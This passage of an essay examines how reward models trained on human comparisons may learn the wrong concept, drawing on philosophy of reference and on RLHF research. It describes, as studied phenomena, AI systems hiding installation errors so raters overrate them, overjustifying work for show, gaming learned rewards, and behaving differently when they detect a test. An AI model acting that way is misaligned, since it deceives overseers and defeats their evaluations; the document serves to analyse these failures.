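L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, raised this problem in 2022 after a talk there by Brian Christian, the author of *The Alignment Problem*. Christian had described the backflip experiment, and *A philosopher’s critique of RLHF* transcribes the exchange that followed. Paul pointed out that the raters already knew what a backflip was, so they could judge which of two clips was closer to one. She was worried about entirely new kinds of events, such as a pandemic, a president who doesn't follow the rule of law, or the internet. People are terrible at predicting or describing such events in advance, and the events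 can invalidate the judgements that a machine has been relying on.

A rater who compared two plans for a grandmother's birthday in 2019 might well have preferred the one with more guests. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, she would probably have chosen the smaller party, though she cared about the grandmother just as much. A model trained on her 2019 choice could predict it perfectly and still give terrible advice in April 2020.

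Christian agreed with Paul and then discussed calibrated uncertainty, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Paul answered that being unsure whether something is A, B or C is different from facing something you can't classify at all. Suppose the robot lifts a parcel with a sticky palm and never closes its fingers. A reward model with only the labels "grasped" and "not grasped" might give each a probability of 50%. This expresses uncertainty about which label is right, but still presupposes that one of them is, when perhaps nobody has decided what to call this or whether it is acceptable.

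In the comments below the transcript, somebody objected that none of this counts against RLHF, because developers can use it to train a model to ask questions when it is confused about what people want. Someone replied that the model must also be confused at the right times. The replier added that developers could in theory expose a model to many extreme surprises and train it to react well or ask, but knew of nobody doing this research. Paul didn't take part in the thread, but her answer to Christian applies to it. If a model asks only when it is unsure which of the possibilities it has is right, it may not ask when the right one is missing.

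Training a model to ask is still a good idea, because it helps whenever the person would know the answer on seeing the case, as with a parcel of an unfamiliar shape. It would have done little about the empty hand in front of the lens, which looked like an ordinary grasp, so nothing would have prompted the network to ask or the rater to doubt what they saw. Asking also can't reveal a preference that nobody has. Another commenter described cases in which people could acceptably go on in way A, B or C, and whichever they pick becomes the outcome. When a model asks about such a case, the person answering makes a decision that the model couldn't have learned beforehand from any amount of feedback.

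One part of Paul's contrast is out of date. She said that people, unlike machines, can learn to judge new things very quickly, almost from a single case. Language models can now often pick up a new category from a few examples in a prompt. But they still need the examples, and someone has to judge those examples before a model can learn from them.

Paul's objection also applies to people. A human assistant who learned her job before 2020 had no settled judgements about a pandemic either, but she took part in the arguments through which people formed them, while a model whose training had ended did not. The objection therefore shows that agreement can support claims only about the kinds of cases on which people have already reached a judgement, but not that feedback fails for backflips.

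### Chains of use

According to another family of theories, past events fix a concept. Kripke proposed one in lectures he gave before he wrote about quus. Suppose a woman overhears the name "Feynman" in a marketplace and learns only that he is a famous physicist. When she repeats the name, she refers to Feynman, although nothing she knows distinguishes him from other famous physicists. She can do this because whom she refers to depends on the chain of speakers connecting her to the people who first gave him the name, not on anything inside her head.

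Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, adapt this idea to machine learning. They imagine a program called SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550 out of 1,000, too low for a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The program learned from past cases that people had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and training rewarded it for matching the labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this history anchors its outputs to the property of being high risk, much as a naming ceremony anchors a name to a baby. They think it would be a mistake to look for the answer in the network's calculations.

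However, labels can anchor a network to more than one property. In one of their examples, a programmer, Pat, labels thousands of old loans but mistakenly marks three people who repaid, A, B and C, as high risk. The network could have learned from examples of *being high risk* or of *being high risk or one of A, B and C*. One possible rule anchors the network to whatever property the cases with the same label in fact share. Another anchors it to the property Pat *intended* the label to indicate.

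Whether the grasping robot's reward model is right about the empty hand depends on which rule we use. The approved clips all showed an object that looked grasped from one camera, so under the shared-property rule a high score means *looking grasped*, and the model is right. Under the intention rule, a high score means *being grasped*, and the model is wrong.

Cappelen and Dever choose between such rules by asking which would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge. This test seems to favour *looking grasped* once the policy has learned its trick. Anyone who takes a high score to mean that the object looks grasped from the camera will learn something true, but those who think it means that the hand holds the object will often be mistaken. This is sensible advice for reading the scores, but following it means giving up on the intended concept rather than showing that the model has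 it.

Cappelen and Dever don't think history settles every case. They describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training, until it disagrees with many of its original labels. It may have become better at detecting cancer than the people who trained it, found a category that is medically more useful than "cancer", or drifted to some irrelevant feature of blood chemistry. They find it plausible that many questions about whether such outputs are still *about* cancer have no answer yet, and will depend on what speakers decide. A patient would care more about which of these three things had happened than about whether the outputs still counted as being about cancer.

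If a random letter generator happened to produce "Kripke was a philosopher", it wouldn't have said anything about Kripke. Koch's causal argument in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* is that a language model is different because it learns from text in which the words already refer to things, and its training preserves this reference. He claims this at least for proper names and what he calls paradigm terms, without assuming that the models have mental states.

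Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have meaning only when the speaker has certain intentions. In their example, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what the object is, so they naturally take her to mean a sports bat. Her statement still seems false, because she was talking about the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no such intention, so nothing determines which kind of bat its sentence is about.

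Kripke's causal chain of reference depends on speakers' intentions. He said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to give it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it to refer to the emperor. A speaker who picks up a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. This seems a good objection to the view that contact with the training text is enough to fix reference.

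Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that language models lack even *implicit* intentions is weaker. They note that the characters b, a, t receive the same vector whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. This is true of a standard model's initial vector, but later layers add information from the surrounding words, so the model's internal state for "bat" differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. They describe an implicit intention as a connection between an internal representation and behaviour, so experiments could show that language models do have such intentions.

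The dispute has limited bearing on certification, because neither view makes what a word refers to a guide to how reliably the model sorts cases. If Koch's argument extends to the word "grasped", a chatbot could use it to refer to grasping while misjudging every grasp, just as the woman in the marketplace could refer to Feynman while being wrong about almost everything to do with him. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a chatbot could mean nothing by the word and still judge every grasp correctly, and they accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from such outputs.

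### The frog and the fly

Teleological accounts, which Ruth Millikan developed in a 1984 book, connect content more closely to success. They hold that what a state represents depends on what natural selection or learning selected it to do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. A diseased heart still has this function even if it pumps badly. Teleological accounts can therefore allow for mistakes, which theories based on dispositions had difficulty doing.

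The standard example is a frog that snaps its tongue at passing flies. Cells in its eye respond to small dark moving things, so it will also snap at a lead pellet rolling past. The frog has made a mistake about the pellet if the state that triggers the snap represents *fly*, but not if it represents *small dark moving thing*. Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things they snapped at were presumably flies or other edible insects. Jerry Fodor concluded in 1990 that we can't determine which description is correct by appealing to selection, because the frogs that did well by snapping at flies were the same ones that did well by snapping at small dark moving things.

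Elliott Sober described a toy that shows why the two descriptions might not be equally good. Balls fall through a series of holes that get smaller towards the bottom, so only the smallest balls reach the floor. These balls all happen to be green. The toy therefore selects green balls, but it selects *for* smallness, because the balls get through due to their size and would still get through if they were painted red.

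This doesn't quite settle the case of the frog, because more than one property of the insects made a difference. An insect set off the tongue because it was small, dark and moving, but it kept the frog alive because it was nourishing. Millikan emphasises what must be present for the rest of the frog to benefit from the signal, which is food, so she counts the response to the pellet as a mistake. Karen Neander emphasises the detector's own function, which is to respond to small, dark, moving things, so she counts the same response as correct.

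Sober's distinction gives a clearer answer for the grasping robot. If an empty hand replaced a real grasp but looked the same on the screen, the rater would make the same choice and the reward wouldn't change. The reward would presumably fall if a box hid the hand, even though the grip stayed the same. The feedback therefore selected *for* the appearance of a grasp, and it selected real grasps only because they usually had that appearance.

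Neander's approach would then suggest that the reward model represents *looking grasped*. Millikan's approach seems to give the same answer, even though it favours food for the frog. A frog that caught only pellets would starve, so the insects help to explain why frogs have the detector. But training would preserve a policy that faked every grasp, because the policy would earn full reward and nothing in the training process required a real grasp.

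The engineers played this part only in the sense that they gave the robot its purpose. They wanted a robot that could hold things, and they would not have kept one that couldn't. A can opener that has never opened a can is still for opening cans, because somebody made it for that purpose. In the same sense, the robot's function was to grasp, and the empty hand was a failure. But the engineers' purpose was the same before and after they drew the white lines, and it began to affect what the robot learned only once a fake grasp could reduce the policy's reward.

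Training has a great advantage over evolution as a source of evidence, because engineers can keep every comparison and retrain a network with some of them changed, while nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs. Even so, a complete record of the feedback might not reveal what a network had learned. If every object that looked grasped in training really was grasped, one training run might produce a network that responds to the grip, and another run, from different random starting weights, might produce one that responds to the appearance of a grip. Both could earn identical rewards on the same clips. A teleological theory can still distinguish the two networks, because each one's detector succeeded by responding to a different property. But to apply the theory, someone would first have to identify that property, either by testing the networks on clips where only one of the two is present or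 by examining their internal workings.

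## What can be proved about learning from comparisons and checks

A lab that keeps every comparison could also pay for many more. More comparisons can settle which goal the raters had in mind only if that goal is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind would rule out every other hypothesis. For human comparisons, this depends mostly on what the raters can see.

### Raters who see everything

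The most encouraging result comes from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They assume that raters see everything the robot does and compare every possible trajectory (a complete course of behaviour) with every other, any number of times. If the raters choose by the logistic rule, their choices determine the *return* of every trajectory, which is the total reward collected along it, except for a constant that could be added to all the returns.

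Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) rely on this result in *When Your AIs Deceive You* and explain it briefly. The logistic function gives a different probability for every lead, so we can calculate the lead from the probability. For example, if raters pick A over B 73% of the time, A must lead by 1 point. Once we know the differences in return between all the trajectories, we can set one trajectory's return to zero and calculate the rest. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change how policies rank, so the raters' choices also determine which policy is best.

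Quus poses no threat here, but only because the raters have already judged every case.

The rewards for individual steps are less certain than their total. Suppose somebody gives the robot an extra 3 points when its hand touches the object and takes 3 points away when the contact ends, as it must by the end of the episode. Every complete trajectory has the same total as before, so no comparison of complete trajectories could reveal the change. The general form of this trick is called potential shaping:

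new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ is a number attached to each state (in the example, 3 for contact and 0 otherwise), and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Over a complete trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the value of Φ at the start. As long as that value is the same wherever the robot starts, the change does not affect which policy is best.

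Comparisons also don't constrain the learned reward for steps that can't occur in training. If the training table has a rim, no trajectory includes an object rolling off the edge, so the learned reward for that could be anything. This does no harm until someone moves the robot to a table without a rim. Skalse and colleagues prove a worse result for rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations instead of comparisons. If rewards can depend on an action's outcome, then wherever actions have different effects in the new environment, demonstrations from the old one don't limit the expected reward the learner may assign to those actions. Comparisons do better because they fix the value of every outcome that could occur in training, though not of outcomes that only the new environment allows.

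The result depends on raters making mistakes in exactly the right proportions. A rater who never made mistakes would choose trajectory A over trajectory B every time, whether A was better by 1 point or by 100, so her choices would reveal the order of the trajectories but not how much better one was than another. The size of the difference matters whenever a policy takes risks. Suppose a dropped object is worth 0, a loose grip 1 and a firm grip some larger amount. An even chance of a firm grip or a drop is worse than a certain loose grip if the firm grip is worth 1.5, but far better if it is worth 10.

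In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with one of Lang's co-authors, Filan calls it a very strange assumption that we can work out exactly how much people prefer A from how often they mistakenly pick B. Emmons agrees that the assumption is generous, but says it suited the paper, which aimed to show what goes wrong even when it holds. Filan suggests asking raters to choose between lotteries instead, such as a guaranteed loose grip and the gamble above. Skalse and colleagues prove that consistent choices between lotteries would determine the returns up to a constant and a choice of scale, even if raters made no mistakes.

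A slightly wrong model of the rater can badly distort the estimated returns. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. If that is true and engineers use the plain logistic formula, they will estimate a real lead of 1 point as 0.9 and a real lead of 5 as 2.8. The returns stay in the right order, but the gaps between them are no longer in proportion. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that what comparisons can identify also depends on the assumed model of the rater. The results are more favourable, for instance, if raters judge how far the behaviour fell short of the best available than if they add up its rewards.

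### Raters who see only part

Lang and colleagues keep the generous assumption about how raters choose but drop the assumption that they see everything. The policy still has access to the full state of the world. The rater sees only an observation, such as a video or a log file, forms a belief about what probably happened, and chooses by the return she expects given that belief. The return as it looks to her is

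G_obs(t) = the sum, over every trajectory u, of B(u | what she sees of t) × G(u)

where G is the true return and B is the probability she gives to u after seeing the observation. Ordinary training treats her choices as if she had seen everything. Provided that each state always produces the same observation, it therefore learns G_obs where it should have learned G, and with unlimited data the policy it favours is whichever one looks best on average.

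Some made-up numbers show how this can go wrong. An AI assistant installs software, and the rater reads only the log. A successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, but the assistant can divert error messages away from the log, so that a failure leaves it clean. If the rater thinks a clean log means success with probability 0.9, she values it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and she values a log that shows a failure at −1. She therefore values the hidden failure 1.8 points more than the visible one, and by the logistic rule she will prefer it about 86% of the time.

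Her belief of 0.9 may well have been accurate before the assistant learned to hide errors. But her choices reward the assistant for hiding them, and her belief becomes less accurate the more it does so.

In the paper's version, the assistant has two packages to install, and if the log doesn't mention the second, the rater may think the assistant never tried to install it. Not trying loses no points, an open failure loses 5, and a hidden failure loses 5 plus a penalty r for the concealment. If the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability p, she expects a loss of p(5 + r), so hiding a failure scores better than showing it whenever this is less than 5. When r is 5, the assistant learns to hide its failures unless she thinks a hidden failure is more likely than not. Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of simulated raters, and in this example the behaviour switched exactly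 where the formula predicts.

They also prove that in every failure of this kind, the rater overestimates the trained policy more than she would a truly best policy, underestimates it less, or both. Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs be how good it looks on average. Suppose the trained policy maximizes J_obs but not J, and the truly best policy maximizes J but not J_obs. The trained policy then looks better and is worse, so its J_obs − J is larger. This difference equals the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy minus the average amount by which she underestimates it, so the first must be higher for the trained policy or the second lower.

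Lang and colleagues call an increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*. Emmons compares it to a child who has to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch. The definition doesn't require the policy to intend anything or to represent what the rater believes, since a policy can arrive at this behavior by trial and error. But it defines deception relative to the best policy, and Filan points out that a policy could therefore count as deceptive merely because it informs the rater less than an ideal one would.

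They call it *overjustification* when underestimation goes down at the expense of the real task. Emmons's example is a child who carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, can see that he is cleaning. A second installation example in the paper shows how hard this is to avoid. A successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant asks for a long log, which the rater dislikes. Let success be worth 5, failure −1 and the long log −1, with an even chance of success. Installing quietly is really worth 2 on average, installing with the long log 1.5, and not trying 0. But if the rater takes silence to mean success with probability q, not trying looks worth 5q. The assistant learns to print the long log if q is below 0.3, and not to install anything if q is above 0.3. It doesn't learn to install quietly for any value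 of q, because doing nothing produces the same silence without the risk of a visible failure.

If the rater knew exactly which policy she was judging and reasoned perfectly about it, her estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and Filan explains why it is hard even to aim for. His belief about the robot affects which robot training produces, so he has to find a belief that is true of the robot that results from it. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that the robot is deceiving him, training will produce one that overjustifies, and if he thinks the chance is 1%, training will produce one that deceives him.

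If we knew the rater's belief, we could perhaps correct for it, and Theorem 5.2 in the paper describes what would remain uncertain. In the made-up example, suppose that success were worth 0 and a hidden failure 8, rather than 1 and −1. The rater would still value a clean log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so she would make the same choices, but the best policy would now be to fail and hide it. In general, her choices stay the same if we add to the true return any change that averages to zero under her belief for every observation, as long as some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce that change. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the *ambiguity*, and no amount of comparison data reduces it.

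Sometimes there is no ambiguity. In the quiet installation example, we can infer the value of everything except a quiet success from other logs, then use the average to work out the value of a quiet success. So even with a perfect model of the rater, methods that model the rater's beliefs can recover the true return in some situations but not in others.

In the results above, only the rater lacks information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that can't see the full state either. A reward model that scores each observation separately can't distinguish situations that look alike, so the learner estimates the hidden state from the whole sequence of observations. The error in the learned reward then depends on both the accuracy of those estimates and the amount of preference data.

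### What 3,000 clean checks establish

In practice, people can make only a limited number of comparisons. Suppose someone compares a finished model's verdicts with those of raters on 3,000 randomly drawn cases and finds no disagreement. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the 900 clean grasps, the model disagrees with raters on fewer than one case in a thousand, with 95% confidence. If people use the model 10 million times, that still allows up to 10,000 disagreements. Lowering the limit to one expected disagreement in 10 million uses would take about 30 million clean checks, three times as many cases as the model will handle.

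This calculation requires no assumption about how the network works or which concepts it might have learned, so it holds even if the model learned one of the strange rivals. But if the sample contains only daytime clips, the bound covers only daytime grasps. The bound also no longer holds if engineers correct the model's mistakes and then rerun the same 3,000 checks, because they have picked the model partly for passing them.

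The bound also doesn't hold when someone else chooses the inputs. A user who finds one input on which the model fails can submit it repeatedly, so a failure that was one in a million among the checks can become common in use. For this reason, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the 0.1% of cases a model got wrong are more informative than its score of 99.9%. It treats a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe attempts to refute it. Großmann (2026) adds in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that AI systems which copy themselves or interact could spread a single failure to many others.

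The bound is also a bound on disagreement with *raters*. Whenever the model is wrong about the concept, it either disagrees with the raters or shares their mistake, so

rate of model errors ≤ rate of disagreement with raters + rate of rater errors

If raters misjudge 2% of grasps, 3,000 clean checks put an upper bound of about 2.1% on the model's error rate, and 3 million would lower it only to about 2%. After the first few thousand checks, a second camera would be a much better use of the money. The 2% must also hold for the cases the model will encounter. A policy trained against these raters may have learned to produce precisely the grasps they misjudge, and then a rate measured before training will be far too low.

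### How the admitted rivals decide the number of examples

A limited number of examples can single out one concept only if someone has ruled out most rival concepts in advance. The number of examples needed depends almost entirely on which rivals they ruled out.

Suppose a pressure sensor gives whole-number readings from 0 to 100, and the concept "held" applies at or above some threshold. If 30 is "not held" and 31 is "held", the threshold must be 31. Two examples are enough because whoever picked them knew where the boundary was. Someone who didn't know could find it with seven questions, by halving the remaining range each time.

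The class could also include every threshold with a single exception. One such concept might count every reading from 31 upwards as held, except 64. Even after 100 of the 101 readings have come out as expected, the last one could then still be the exception, so somebody has to check all 101. In the 1990s Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns introduced the *teaching dimension*, which is the number of well-chosen examples a teacher needs to single out the hardest-to-teach concept in a given class. Adding the single exceptions raises it from 2 to 101. If single exceptions were allowed for the small greyscale images discussed earlier, it would be a number with about 17,000 digits.

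Dismissing the exceptions as silly is usually right for a sensor reading, but it relies on an assumption about what training tends to produce, as does appealing to Lewis's natural properties. Lang and colleagues similarly point out that, without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can pick out the true return among those that fit the feedback.

### Models that can tell when they are tested

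One kind of exception is much less silly than the others, because it coincides with the difference between a test and ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers models that receive a signal correlated with being tested, such as a typical format of test questions. The main theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
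2. The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on the signal.
3. Two different models exist that behave identically in all the tested situations but differently in others.

No test confined to those situations can distinguish the two models. Both models give every answer the same probability in every tested situation, so both are equally likely to produce any given test record, and no way of reading the records can identify the model better than guessing.

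The third assumption is very close to the conclusion itself. The argument would also work for models that couldn't detect testing, as long as the two models differed somewhere outside the tests. So the theorem gives no new reason to think that such pairs are common among real models. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. It doesn't imply that behavioural tests are useless, and it leaves open whether evidence from inside a model could distinguish the two models.

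A model's ability to recognise a test weakens the statistical bound far more. The 3,000 clean checks are evidence about real use only if real use resembles the checks. A model that could recognise the checks might pass every one and still fail in half of its real uses.

Santos-Grueiro also proves a limit on how far behaviour can differ between tests and use:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between testing and real use in the probability of any kind of response. I is the mutual information, which measures how much the model's input reveals about which setting it is in. If the only clue is a phrase that occurs in 57% of test prompts and 43% of real ones, I is about 0.01 (in natural units), and V can be at most about 14 percentage points. A model that refuses whenever it sees the phrase, and complies otherwise, reaches this limit, so a clue only slightly better than chance can still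 make a noticeable difference. With no clue, I is zero and the model's average behaviour must be the same in both settings. That condition is very demanding because the model's input includes the prompts themselves, so the tests would have to be a fair sample of real use.

### Sampling requirements as well as cases

A random sample of clips from one camera would never have shown that the hand was empty. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose sampling requirements as well as cases. A requirement consists of a way to score errors, a source of examples, and the highest acceptable average error. They call their framework Aligned-PAC, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning from random examples.

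A self-driving car might be required to imitate human drivers on wide roads and to avoid collisions in rare hazards. On a single overall score, a car could offset its collisions by imitating human drivers slightly better on wide roads, because hazards are so rare. Aligned-PAC prevents this by giving each requirement its own threshold, so exceeding one threshold doesn't compensate for missing another. The model trains on some requirements, and an evaluator then tests it on new ones drawn at random from the same population.

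Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing this takes. They measure how badly a model violates a requirement by squaring the amount by which its error exceeds the threshold, with errors on a scale from 0 to 1. The quantity to estimate is the average violation across the whole population of requirements minus the average across the training ones. To get within ε of it with probability 1 − δ, their simplest method uses

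8 ln(4/δ) / ε² fresh requirements, with 1/ε examples for each

and the same number of examples again from the training requirements. For an accuracy of 0.1 with 95% confidence, this comes to 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples. An accuracy of 0.05 takes 14,023 requirements and about 561,000 examples, although a more elaborate method brings the number of examples down.

The guarantee is fairly loose for the amount of work it takes. Violations are squared, so a model that exceeded every threshold by 0.3 would have an average violation of only 0.09, which an estimate accurate to 0.1 might miss. But the theorem holds for any model, however it was trained, and a held-out requirement that used a second camera would have caught the grasping robot at once.

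However, nobody has a population of 3,506 requirements for *being grasped* to draw from at random. People would have to write them, and if all the writers had the same camera in mind, a robot that faked its grasps would meet every requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that faithfully capture what people intend is still an open problem.

### Computational limits

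Großmann argues from existing results in computer science that no general procedure can certify alignment in open-ended use. A network's weights determine its output for every input, but these results limit how far a proof about the network can replace sampling.

Several of these results concern programs with no limit on their memory or running time. Interesting questions about what such programs will do are in general *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure answers all of them correctly. Großmann cites a 2026 paper by Ayushi Agarwal that extends this to alignment. But the grasping robot's reward model is a fixed network that takes images of a fixed size, so undecidability doesn't apply to it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the same distinction. A procedure can always determine whether a safety property holds for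 a fixed finite system, but in the worst case it may take impossibly long.

The results about running time are relevant to restricted tasks. Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of networks of ReLUs, a very common kind of artificial neuron, is NP-complete. No known method for problems in this class stays fast on the hardest cases as the network grows. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. A small network that does one narrow job may be easy to verify.

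The difficulty also depends on how much error we can accept. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that, under general conditions, impossibility results for zero error carry over to small positive error rates. This can't apply to the kind of guarantee that random checks provide, because if 3,000 checks on a fair sample of cases find no disagreement, the disagreement rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, regardless of how many possible inputs there are. Any computational barrier must therefore concern much smaller error rates, or guarantees that leave no chance of being mistaken.

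A proof needs a formal statement of what to prove, and for a concept that people teach through feedback, the lack of one is a more basic obstacle than running time. An engineer could reasonably try to verify a formal statement such as "The fingers never press with more than 20 newtons." But nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show an object being grasped, which is largely why raters are needed. With one camera, the same array may also come from either a real grasp or an empty hand.

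## Experiments in which the intended feature is known

Nobody can write down which pixels show a grasp, but researchers can choose a simpler goal that they can write down. They train a network on feedback that fits this goal, using cases where another feature usually accompanies it, and then test the network on cases where only one of the two is present. Because they know the right answer in every case, they can tell from the tests which feature the network followed, which they could not tell from its agreement with the training feedback.

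The simplest example is the video game CoinRun, in which a player has to get past obstacles and reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The agents still avoided the obstacles, so they had kept their skills but were using them for the wrong goal. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) describe the agents as confusing "getting the coin" with running to the right.

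In CoinRun, the game gave the correct reward every time. The failure was in the policy, which went to where the coin had been during training. Human feedback adds a reward model, which can learn the wrong feature before the policy has learned anything.

### Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used three simulated tasks, each with a formula for the true reward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm.

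The researchers took a policy that already did the task well and made it act at random anywhere from none to all of the time. This gave them 324 runs of very mixed quality. They used the formula to pick the better run in every possible pair, which made 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons, all of them correct. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained one policy to score highly on the reward model and another to score highly on the true formula. The table gives each policy's averages over three repetitions.

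| Task | New comparisons the reward model got right | Success rate, policy trained on the reward model | Success rate, policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the bad policy in the third column higher than the good one. In feeding, it gave the bad policy 277 points and the good one 124, while the true formula gave them −27 and 129. Too little training therefore doesn't explain the bad policies' failure, because they had learned to score highly on the reward model.

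In the feeding task, the robot nearly always approached the mouth from in front, and the reward model learned the wrong function of the spoon's position. If position is measured along a line through the head, with the mouth at 0 and the space in front of the face negative, then moving the spoon from −10 to 0 increases its position and decreases its distance from the mouth. The rules "a larger position value is better" and "a shorter distance is better" therefore fit the recorded runs about equally well. Past the mouth, position and distance both increase, so only the first rule rewards moving the spoon further. The policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it, and the reward model scored this higher than feeding the person.

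The wrong rule here is simpler than the right one because it has no turning point at the mouth, whereas quus looks more complicated than plus. The true reward depends on the spoon's position, so the reward model combined a relevant feature in the wrong way rather than relying on an irrelevant feature that happened to accompany the right one.

The 1,770 test comparisons didn't reveal the mistake because they came from 60 new runs of the same noisy expert, which also approached from in front. The test was a fair random sample of that expert's behaviour, so it would have supported a statistical bound on the reward model's errors, but only for runs like those. Training a policy on the reward model produces different runs and pushes the policy towards those that the reward model overrates.

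Similarly, in Reacher, faster joints went with slightly higher reward in the recorded runs, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy then folded up the arm and spun it much faster than in any recorded run. At that speed, even a small weight added more to the score than reaching the target did. The reward model correctly scored a run with a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it gave its highest score to an arm that was both folded and spinning.

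Tien and colleagues found that adding comparisons helped much more in feeding than in itch scratching. When they increased the number from 780 to 52,326, success in feeding rose from 5.7% to 60.3%. Success in itch scratching rose only from 0% to 1.3%, although the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons rose from 86.9% to 92.8%. All 52,326 comparisons were among the same 324 runs, so the data were less varied than the number suggests.

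### What the reward model can see

The true reward in the Reacher task depends only on the distance between the arm's tip and the target and on how hard the joints push. The reward model that Tien and colleagues trained also received distractors, namely the joints' angles and speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing all of them improved the resulting policy drastically, and the policy did worse the more of them were left in. In the feeding task, removing distractors didn't help, because the main mistake concerned the spoon's position, which the reward model needed.

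Larger reward models were not reliably better either. The policy improved steadily as the reward model grew only in feeding, with the largest set of comparisons. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards directly, on a scale where 0 means they are equivalent. On the recorded runs, which supplied the data, a larger network came slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 against 0.233), but on the states that policies visited during training, it was further away (0.707 against 0.598).

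Noisy raters had a more surprising effect. Tien and colleagues simulated raters who choose by the logistic rule, which made slightly under 3% of the labels wrong. Reward models trained on these labels did at least as well on test comparisons as those trained on perfect labels, but led to much worse policies. In one case, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced a worse policy than one trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy. Mistakes that follow the logistic rule were useful in the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which assumes unlimited data. With a few thousand comparisons of similar runs, they seem mostly to have made wrong hypotheses harder to rule out.

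In another set of feeding runs, a policy trained with a reward model that could see everything relevant succeeded 97.3% of the time, so the task can be learned from comparisons. When the food was hidden from the reward model, success fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy that also couldn't see the food, but was trained on the true reward, still succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the policy didn't need to see the food as long as the reward took it into account. With the grasping robot, the problem was the rater's limited view. Here the labels were right about the food, but the reward model couldn't connect them to it because the food was missing from its input.

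Itch scratching failed even though the reward model had all the necessary measurements. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since its last contact, and doesn't press too hard. More comparisons, a larger network and the removal of distractors were not enough, but performance improved sharply when Tien and colleagues added a single input indicating whether the robot had just scratched.

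This is a practical version of the point about "green" and "grue", with the network's inputs as part of its vocabulary. The remedy is hard to copy because an engineer who could compute "grasped" and feed it to the reward model would have little need for raters.

Tien and colleagues also tried the popular safeguard of penalising policies for straying from the kind of behaviour in the training data. The policies got worse because they learned to exploit the penalty too. Tien and colleagues suspect that other versions of the penalty could work.

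The results in the table can't be used to estimate how often reward models learn the wrong feature, because Tien and colleagues picked their main tasks for showing this failure. They also tried Half Cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run. With 7,140 comparisons, the reward model scored the policy trained on it and the good policy about equally. With 52,326, it scored the good policy far higher. The true reward in Half Cheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. However, the misleading correlation in the feeding task arose naturally, because people eat from the front.

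### One method, different lessons

Chen and colleagues deliberately built misleading correlations into six small grid worlds called Confusing Minigrid. In three of them, the agent carried a glass of water, which rippled while the agent moved and settled when it stopped. If every recorded agent walked straight to the goal and stopped there, still water was a good sign that it had arrived, but an agent rewarded for still water could earn the reward by standing anywhere. In the other three, the goal was paired with a particular place or colour in about 90% of the training environments. For example, the agent had to fetch a key, and most keys were yellow in training, but in testing keys came in every colour equally often.

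*Picking up something yellow* is not strictly a rival concept in the last example, because some of the feedback contradicts it. A person might notice the exceptions and reject the concept, but a network may well learn it anyway if training rewards being right on most cases.

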